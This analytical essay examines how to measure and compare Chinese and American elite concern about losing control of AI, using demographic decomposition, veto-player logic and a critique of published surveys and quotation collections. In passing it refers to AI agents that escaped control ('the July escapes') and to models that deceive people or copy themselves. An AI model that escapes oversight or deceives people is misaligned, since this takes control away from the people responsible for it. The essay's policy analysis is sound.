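In 1955, Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a way to separate the two parts. According to *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025), she wanted to know how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from differences in make-up, such as age. A town full of retired people can have a high death rate even if its residents are healthy for their age. In the AI example, professions take the place of age groups, and concern scores take the place of death rates.

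We first calculate the real differences in concern by multiplying each group's average share across the two samples by the difference between the two countries' scores for that group.

- Leaders: their average share is (0.2 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.5, and 0.5 × (2 − 0) = 1.0.
- Scientists: their average share is (0.8 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.5, and 0.5 × (3 − 3) = 0.

The real part of the gap is 1.0, and all of it comes from the leaders.

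Each group's contribution to the effect of sampling is the average of its scores in the two countries, multiplied by the difference between its shares.

- Leaders: their average score is (2 + 0) ÷ 2 = 1, and 1 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.6.
- Scientists: their average score is (3 + 3) ÷ 2 = 3, and 3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.8.

The sampling part is 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, and the two parts add up to the original 2.2. More than half of the apparent national difference comes from which people the researcher included.

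If both samples had been half scientists and half leaders, China would have averaged 2.5 and the United States 1.5, a gap of 1.0. If the researcher had instead followed Chinese politicians and met American scientists, in the same lopsided proportions, China would have averaged 2.2 and the United States 2.4, making the United States look slightly more worried.

Kitagawa's choice to average the two countries' shares affects the split. If we used only the American sample's shares, the real part would be 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, leaving 0.6 for sampling. With only the Chinese sample's shares, it would be 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, leaving 1.8. Averaging is a reasonable compromise when neither sample is an obvious standard, but the resulting split of 1.0 real and 1.2 from sampling is less exact than it looks.

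Kitagawa designed the method for rates, such as the share of people who die in a year. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that it is a special case of the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which also covers averages like these. They point out that a researcher using Kitagawa's method needs only the figures for each group. That could be very useful for a survey of Chinese scientists, who might speak more freely if the researchers never released their individual answers.

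The real part of the gap, 1.0, still needs an explanation. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer’s disease* uses Kitagawa's method to compare deaths among women and men, and cautions that the arithmetic does not identify a cause. Likewise, the 1.0 measures the difference between what Xi and Trump said, but it does not show whether Xi was more afraid or his speeches were better written.

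### When one refusal is enough

An average lets a worried group make up for an unworried one. America's score of 0.7 for a national agreement comes entirely from scientists, companies and security services, none of whom can sign one. If the president refuses, there is no agreement, however worried those groups are.

The veto rule is a better guide for decisions that need several people's consent. It treats the lowest score among those people as the limit. The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied the same pattern in public goods, which benefit everyone in a community. In his example, each resident of a low-lying island builds part of the dike that keeps out the sea, and the island floods if the weakest part breaks. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes this as X = min xᵢ, where each xᵢ is one person's contribution and X is what the community gets.

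An agreement between the United States and China needs both presidents' support, so the lower of their two scores sets the limit. In September Xi was at 2 and Trump was at 0, so the limit was 0. When Trump was at 1 in November, the limit rose to 1. If American scientists moved from 3 to 4, America's average would rise by 0.1, but the limit would stay the same. A treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the voting senators, which could lower the limit but never raise it.

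The limit applies only to what a government will give up because it fears losing control of AI, so it doesn't rule out measures that require giving up little, such as September's incident channel.

Trump's attitude to domestic rules is harder to put into numbers. News Made Clear also reports him saying that he would not veto reasonable safeguards, but that he objected to measures that would destroy trillions of dollars in value. He might accept a law requiring companies to report escaped agents but veto one that made them hold back their best models. Congress may not find out what he considers reasonable until it sends him a bill.

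For a risky step, such as releasing a model, one worried veto player can stop it, so we take the highest score instead. Suppose a Chinese company head who scores 1 needs clearance from a regulator who scores 2. The relevant score is 2, as long as the regulator would actually use its power out of worry about losing control. If an American company head who scores 3 can decide alone, the relevant score is 3. The Chinese regulator therefore narrows the gap between the two countries from 2 points to 1.

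Many decisions involve both bargaining and a veto. For example, companies and officials might argue for months over the text of an agreement before a president accepts or rejects it. The average is then a rough guide to what the draft will contain, and the veto rule is a rough guide to whether the president will accept it.

### When the two countries need different weights

So far, each group has had the same weight in both countries. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but it assumes that a president or a company has as much say in one country as in the other.

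In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis counts only one veto player in a system with a dominant party, but several in a presidential or federal system. China is much closer to the first and the United States fits the second. Policy becomes harder to change, he argues, as the number of veto players grows or their views move further apart. Xi should therefore get more weight than Trump for most national decisions.

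Within the executive branch, Trump's weight is probably very high. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played down a disagreement with the commerce secretary over chip restrictions by saying that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". A cabinet member would say that in public whatever happened in private, but it is still a good reason not to treat Bessent's score of 2 as offsetting the president's.

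American companies can usually decide for themselves whether to delay a model, so their weight can stay at 0.7. Chinese companies need clearance for a public launch from a regulator that follows the Party's direction, so suppose we give China's companies and its leader 0.4 each, and its scientists and security services 0.1 each. China's score becomes (2 × 0.4) + (3 × 0.1) + (1 × 0.4) + (1 × 0.1) = 1.6 instead of 1.3, and the gap narrows from −1.2 to −0.9.

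Different weights can also produce a gap between countries whose people are equally worried. If both leaders scored 1, both sets of companies scored 3 and all the other groups scored 2, then with the weights just described China would score 2.0 and the United States 2.6. The United States would score higher because the companies, which are the most worried group, count for more there.

Using different weights for the two countries has the same arithmetic effect as a lopsided sample, but a better sample would not remove the resulting gap, because it reflects how the two countries make decisions. It would still be wrong to describe the gap as a difference in how much Chinese and American elites worry, so a researcher who uses different weights should also publish the result with equal ones.

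### Are the steps the same size?

The formula gives a move from 0 to 1 the same weight as a move from 2 to 3, which the concern scale does not justify. Mentioning a danger in a list takes very little effort, while urging a specific action can make powerful enemies.

We can find out how much this matters by changing the spacing. Suppose the move from 2 to 3 is twice as large as each of the earlier ones, so that a group at step 3 counts as 4 in the formula. The results become:

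| Decision | China | United States | Gap | Gap with even steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in particular | 2.0 | 2.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| National agreement | 2.0 | 0.9 | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| Company practice | 1.4 | 3.3 | −1.9 | −1.2 |

The tie disappears, so the exact zero is not a reliable result. The other two gaps keep their signs. If steps 1 and 2 still count as 1 and 2, step 3 would have to count as more than 15 to reverse the gap for a national agreement. That is hard to believe, so this objection only slightly weakens that result.

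Another option is to add up the influence of all groups at or above a certain step, rather than averaging the steps. For a national agreement, groups at step 2 or higher have 0.8 of the influence in China and 0.2 in the United States. For step 3 or higher, the figures are 0.1 and 0.2. People who at least call loss of control serious therefore have more influence in China, but those who urge specific action have slightly less. This method depends only on the order of the steps, and it shows a reversal that the average hides.

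### How much guessing the weights matters

Nobody can look up the correct weight for a president or a company. Even in the EU, which publishes its voting rules, estimates of each member state's power vary widely. Golub reports that 15 informed people, asked to rate that power from 0 to 100, gave Germany ratings from 45 to 100 and Luxembourg ratings from 0 to 95.

Formal power was not a reliable substitute. When researchers based the weights on voting rules, the model's predictions were typically off by 17 to 27 points on a 100-point scale, no more accurate than a plain average of what everyone wanted. A researcher who uses an organisation chart to weight elite groups' views on AI will probably have similar problems.

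Golub used a computer to search for the weights that best predicted the outcomes of 162 disputed issues. The errors shrank, but some of the weights were very odd. Under one common procedure, Germany, France, Italy and Britain all came out with no power. The biggest improvement came from a procedure with only 12 issues and 17 adjustable weights, so Golub warns against reading much into it. The United States and China have made even fewer joint decisions about AI, so fitting weights to those decisions would be hopeless.

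Reporting a range, together with the weights at which the sign flips, is more useful. In the national agreement example, the leader's weight can vary from 0.5 to 0.9, with the other three groups sharing the rest equally.

| Trump's score | Gap if leader's weight is 0.5 | Gap if it is 0.7 | Gap if it is 0.9 | Weight at which the sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.7 | +1.2 | +1.7 | 0.25 |
| 1 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.8 | 0.4 |
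| 2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | None |

If Trump scores 0 or 1, China scores higher than the United States at every weight in that range. Disputing this result by changing the weight means arguing that the leader has less than 0.4 of the say over a national agreement, which is hard to defend in either country. Disputing Trump's score is more promising, because a 2 puts the United States slightly ahead at all three weights.

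For company practice, the missing Chinese scores affect the result more than the weights do. With the companies' weight fixed at 0.7, a Chinese company score anywhere from 0 to 3 would put the gap between −1.9 and +0.2. China would score higher than the United States overall only if its companies scored above about 2.7. The United States therefore probably scores higher, but a few candid interviews with Chinese executives could change that.

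It is better to keep Chinese companies in the formula and report the wide range than to leave them out because they have no score. Leaving them out would divide all the weight among the other three groups and raise China's score from 1.3 to 2.0, because the views of scientists and Xi would in effect be counted as the views of executives who had said almost nothing.

Researchers should also write down their weights before they score anyone, since it is easy to justify whichever weights give the expected answer. The scores will need updating more often than the weights. Trump's score may be the first to change, since he and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne.

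## Checking published comparisons

Few published comparisons of Chinese and American worry about AI state how they weight each group's views, so readers have to work out whose views went into them. Readers can ask whom the author sampled in each country, which risk the author asked about, what the author concluded, and how much of that conclusion holds when each group is compared only with its counterpart. This check leaves out whose predictions came true, because a badly chosen sample can still lead to a correct forecast.

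This section examines six works. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, compiled statements from both countries, and MIRI collected encouraging statements from China. Thompson interviewed specialists. Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* ("China has no time for AI panic"), reported that people worried about catastrophe are very hard to find there. Sheehan and Zhuang studied how China received the idea of a slowdown. The sixth work is a survey of Chinese university students.

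| Work | Chinese sample | American sample | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and Durgin | Mostly academics, plus a technical standard | Mostly legislators | Extreme risks from advanced AI |
| MIRI | Leaders, diplomats and scholars | None | Willingness to cooperate |
| Thompson | A dozen experts' impressions | The same experts' impressions | How each country sees advanced AI |
| Lin | Engineers, safety specialists, business people | Company heads and politicians in the news | Loss of control and a slowdown |
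| Sheehan and Zhuang | Officials and state media; tech and policy circles | A general comparison only | A slowdown |
| Student survey | 1,028 students | Earlier polls of American adults | AI's benefits and several risks |

### Collections of worried statements

Akash Wasil of Georgetown University and Tim Durgin, an independent researcher, wanted to base discussion of the two countries on quotations because they thought it was often partisan. They searched in Chinese for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and Durgin translated statements that had no English version. They concluded that experts in both countries had expressed concern about AGI, intelligence explosions and AI systems that escape human control.

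The people the paper quotes did say such things, but they do different jobs in the two countries. Under safety and security, the paper gives seven Chinese quotations, four from academics and three from one document by TC260, the standards committee that later wrote China's safety frameworks. Of the five American quotations, three come from members of Congress, one from Dario Amodei and one from Yoshua Bengio, who works in Canada. The lists include no Chinese legislator or company head and no scientist who works in the United States, so there is no matched pair to compare. The joint statements elsewhere in the paper are better for this comparison because scientists from both countries signed the same text.

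The TC260 quotations also mix two risks. In one, TC260 tells companies to be careful with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The other two are about forbidden content, and one of those requires companies to suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" prompts three times in a row or five times in a day. Wasil and Durgin noticed this and list attention to political content as a difference between the countries.

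A bigger limitation is that the paper's search covered only statements acknowledging extreme risks. The paper states that it was not meant to describe the debate over how likely those risks are. Such a search will miss Yann LeCun and any Chinese professor who thinks the danger is a fantasy, so the paper could contain the same quotations whether 5% or 95% of Chinese AI scientists were worried.

It is still useful evidence that the worry existed by 2024 among people with access to both governments. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that people who can't read Chinese sometimes assume there is no such discussion in China. The two researchers also warn that their selection was subjective and incomplete, that it left out private discussions, and that the debate could change quickly. It has changed since then. They wrote that China had announced no plans for a formal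 AI safety institute, but CnAISDA launched in February 2025.

MIRI's memo is more openly selective. Its opening describes it as a compilation of statements demonstrating a Chinese desire to coordinate on AI. Wanting to coordinate is different from fearing a loss of control, and sorting the memo's twelve entries by speaker shows the difference.

Six entries come from Chinese leaders or diplomats. In the words MIRI quotes, only two of those six mention AI getting beyond human control: Xi's July speech and a 2023 speech by China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, who compared uncontrolled AI to a "runaway wild horse". In the others, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warns about reckless competition between countries, Premier Li Qiang asks for a global framework, the foreign ministry supports an international institution, and Xi agrees with Biden about nuclear weapons. A government could want all of those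 things without being afraid of AI. (MIRI could have made its case stronger here. The foreign ministry's 2023 initiative also calls for keeping AI under human control, but the memo quotes other parts of it.)

Five of the remaining entries come from scholars, who are much blunter about the danger. Zeng Yi appears in four of the twelve entries. The last entry is the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement on AI safety that the United States also signed, so it isn't evidence that either country is more worried.

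The memo includes no American statements. Someone in Beijing could produce an equally encouraging collection about the United States from Amodei's essay, California's SB 53, the Obernolte-Trahan draft and Bessent's November speech, without quoting Trump. A reader who wants a comparison has to find American statements to pair with the Chinese ones, matching Trump with Xi and perhaps Stuart Russell with Zeng. MIRI makes this fairly easy by giving the date, occasion and source of each statement. The memo works well as it is for an American negotiator who wants to remind Chinese officials of what their own leaders have said.

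### What the interviewers found

Thompson wanted to test an argument he often heard from people in the AI industry, that America should slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. He noticed that many of them began with "I'm not a China expert, but…". He said he wasn't one either, so he spent two weeks in September calling and emailing a dozen China experts, and arranged their answers under seven questions.

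His sample therefore consists of observers of Chinese elites. Those he quotes on how the two countries see AI include Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk and Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a think tank in Washington. Their evidence is second-hand, but they have watched several Chinese groups for years, which a single Chinese official or engineer may not have done.

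Thompson also shows where they disagree. Chorzempa calls himself an outlier because he thinks Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. He adds that these companies see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on alignment and security. Thompson quotes an essay by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who writes that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world.

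Neither of them directly describes fear of losing control, but their accounts suggest why a well-informed Chinese engineer might be calm about it. An engineer who expects AGI to arrive slowly may think there will be time to notice problems, and one who expects to borrow American safety methods may think someone else is already working on them. After matching, the interviews suggest that technical people in the two countries expect different things from AI, but they don't show that one country's elites worry more than the other's.

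Lin spoke to Chinese engineers and AI safety specialists. They told her they knew about the existential risks but saw loss of control as an American problem for now, and were much more concerned with catching up. She also quotes Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, who said Chinese AI might not yet be capable enough to create the catastrophic risks that American companies fear. She describes this view as widespread in the industry.

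Part of Lin's conclusion still holds if we compare people at companies in both countries. In the same months, American chief executives and more than a thousand employees of leading American developers were publicly discussing how to slow down AI development. Her interviewees sound less urgent, and sampling is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Her claim that China lacks doomsayers is weaker. It comes just after a passage on propaganda and opinion polls, so it is mainly about the Chinese public, and she then treats the AI community's lack of concern as a consequence. But her specialists say that the danger hasn't reached China yet, not that it doesn't exist. That fits the idea that Chinese companies are calmer because they are behind the frontier.

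Another reporter's article, *I Met With China’s Top AI Experts. They’re Freaking Out, Too*, has nearly the opposite headline. The reporter had been to a large AI conference in Beijing with sessions on recursive self-improvement. People who go to such sessions have probably thought about runaway AI more than the average engineer at a company trying to catch up with OpenAI. Both reporters may have described the people they met accurately, but editors or readers go wrong when they treat those people as representative of China.

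### A study that separates the groups

Sheehan and Zhuang avoid much of this trouble by asking what different Chinese groups thought about a slowdown. They begin with a sequence of events that most September coverage missed. In June and July, Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and over a thousand AI company employees said that safety might require deliberately slowing development. Chinese media covered some of this, but the government made no official statement. The harsh official response came only after Amodei's September 12 essay, in which he named the Chinese Communist Party as a rival.

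This comparison suggests what the officials were reacting to, but it isn't a clean experiment, because Amodei's essay was also more detailed and more famous than the earlier statements. Sheehan and Zhuang find that the foreign ministry and state newspapers said little about slowing down itself and a great deal about how Amodei and others talk about China. They write that if someone presents both a policy proposal and an attack on the Party, the Party will always focus on the attack. Observers who took "fearmongering" as China's verdict on AI safety were relying on the group with the strongest reason to answer an insult.

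The study finds scepticism outside government. Some Chinese writers doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. Some influential members of China's AI policy community told the researchers they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response. But Sheehan and Zhuang caution that the wider technical and policy community is "in no way embracing pacing".

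The study is about a remedy, so it doesn't directly measure concern about losing control. It also says more about China than about the United States, though it presents the Chinese scepticism as mirroring American reactions. Comparing elites in similar roles supports that view, within limits. In September the Chinese foreign ministry and the American president were both dismissive, and policy specialists in both countries were arguing about whether a slowdown was sincere or feasible. The large national gap in the headlines came mostly from comparing Chinese officials with American company heads.

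The private conversations are the most interesting part of the study and the hardest to check. Chinese advisers who are willing to discuss frontier risks with an American think tank may be more worried than their colleagues. Two weeks after the study appeared, Gao Wen and other senior advisers rejected a slowdown at the Hong Kong forum that Faisal describes. This doesn't refute the study, since they were speaking in public and may not have been among the people the researchers spoke to, but it shows why the interest in pacing should be attributed to only some advisers.

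### When "elite" means students

In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 518 students there and 510 at Tsinghua University, China's other leading university. The title of their report accurately refers to "elite Chinese students", but it is misleading to cite the results as the opinion of Chinese elites.

About 80% of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and 7.5% disagreed. They ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. About 17% agreed that AI might threaten the existence of the human race, while 64% disagreed.

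These answers depend a good deal on the wording. The ranking compared AI with nuclear war, so a student could be quite worried about AI and still put it last. When the researchers asked which risks *from AI* were most concerning, existential risk received the second-most first-place votes, after surveillance. Quoted separately, the two results could give opposite impressions of the same students.

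American adults also ranked AI last in a poll by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, on which the researchers had closely modelled their survey, so the low ranking is not peculiar to China. On another question taken from that poll, about worry in daily life, roughly 49% of the students were largely unworried, compared with 72% of the American adults. That question alone would suggest that the Chinese were more anxious. The comparison on extinction suggested the opposite. In a YouGov poll with similar wording, 44% of American adults thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause it.

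Being enrolled at a university gave none of the students the power to approve a model, sign an agreement or write a regulation. The researchers argue that many graduates of the two universities will become influential, which is probably true but will take decades. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, puts the average age of high-level Party leaders at about 60. A student who was 20 in 2024 will reach that age in 2064, and both AI and the student will have changed a lot by then.

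The survey compares students at two Chinese universities with American figures from polls of ordinary adults, most of them conducted about a year earlier. Students at Harvard or Stanford would be the obvious counterparts. The researchers mention the difference in dates and say they don't know how far their students resemble the wider Chinese population. Within those limits, the survey is helpful because outsiders rarely get to question this group. The researchers also took some care in collecting responses, using online platforms open only to current students and excluding people from outside the two universities.

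Sheehan's sample is much smaller but closer to the people who matter for policy. He asked roughly 12 Chinese AI policy specialists, who inform government regulation and company policy, to rank seven risks over the coming decade. They ranked AI's effect on jobs sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, when it was almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the other five risks, including catastrophic risk.

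So catastrophe was not the main worry of these advisers a few months before the July escapes. A ranking can't show how much it worried them, and Sheehan himself calls the exercise "very unscientific", since the group was selected and its answers may not reflect deeply held beliefs. A matched comparison would require a dozen American policy advisers to rank the same list. Even so, the twelve advisers' answers are more relevant to this question than those of a thousand students, because the advisers help shape Chinese rules.

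The word "elites" can mislead even when it refers to older people. In *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, Fu (2025) uses it for sceptics in Chinese media, policy, academic and scientific circles. Fu rightly notes that analyses of the AI race often overlook debates inside China. But these sceptics mostly object to hype, uncoordinated deployment and effects on labour, and safety is just one of several concerns. Someone who thinks AI is overhyped has less reason than most people to expect it to escape human control, so a reader who counted Fu's sceptics as worried about that would mistake evidence of less worry for evidence of more.

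### Four recurring errors

A common mistake is to compare one country's scientists with the other's politicians. Sheehan came close to it in his interview with Thompson, when he said that American "safety people" had long been drawn to the idea that AGI was near, and that "China's political leadership has not". He may be right about both groups, but they are different kinds of group. Among Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao also thinks AGI is arriving quickly. The American counterpart to China's political leadership in September was Trump, who was not a safety researcher.

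Other published comparisons have the same problem. A column in The Straits Times contrasts Silicon Valley's fear of rogue agents with "Beijing's" fear of social disorder, and its main evidence for Beijing is an essay by Chen Yixin, the security minister. An American intelligence chief would be a fairer match for him. Chinese writers also group Americans together. The *Global Times* article by Qi presents Amodei, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as sharing a wish to contain China, although Amodei was asking for a slowdown that Johnson had just ruled out. All three do want an American lead, so the article has a point about competition, but it would be a poor guide to which of them fears losing control of AI.

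Another error is to treat public opinion as elite opinion. The New York Times introduced its March article on China's missing "doomers" by saying that both policymakers and the public were optimistic. The article's main figures come from a KPMG survey of 47 countries, in which 69% of people in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. The survey polled members of the public, and its question covered everything from medical chatbots to unemployment. The article is better than its use of the survey suggests, because it also reports Xi's warning to the Party's leaders.

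A later report in the same newspaper raises the problem again. According to Newtalk's *紐時：中國對AI末日論存疑 認為是發展國家的強大力量* (2026) ("New York Times: China doubts AI doomsday theories and sees a powerful force for national development"), the report said that many Chinese people find it almost unthinkable that the Party could lose control of a technology, having watched it lock down whole cities during the pandemic. This plausibly explains the public's confidence, but officials who remember how hard the lockdowns were to run may be less confident. Censorship also makes public acceptance of AI look more complete than it is, as Wang warns.

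Readers are less likely to notice when a comparison counts quotations without considering each speaker's influence, because a long list of quotations looks thorough. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode about a two-week trip in July 2026, draws on conversations with researchers, company leaders and ordinary residents. The host promised not to name them or their institutions, which probably made them more candid. But without names, listeners can't tell whether a worried remark came from someone who can delay a model or someone who only uses one. Others can check only the published papers and speeches he discusses, which he links to.

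Sources can also overlap. Sheehan co-wrote the study of the slowdown debate, ran the ranking exercise and was one of Thompson's dozen experts. He is often consulted because he is one of the best-informed foreigners on this subject, but if those three works agree, part of the agreement is his own view repeated.

The last error is to treat one month's statements as settled views. Lin's article and the *New York Times* report summarised by Newtalk appeared within a day of each other in late September, when Chinese officials, engineers and journalists were responding to Amodei. By October 6, Thorbecke was writing that threats to jobs and possible attacks on critical infrastructure made it harder for China to dismiss the alarm as an American obsession. On the American side, Amodei and Trump both shifted their positions during 2026.

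A reader can partly correct for this by looking up what the same person said before and after the month in question. Sheehan's small ranking exercise is more useful here than many larger surveys because he ran a version of it twice. Without the 2024 answers, the 2026 worry about jobs might have looked like a permanent Chinese concern.
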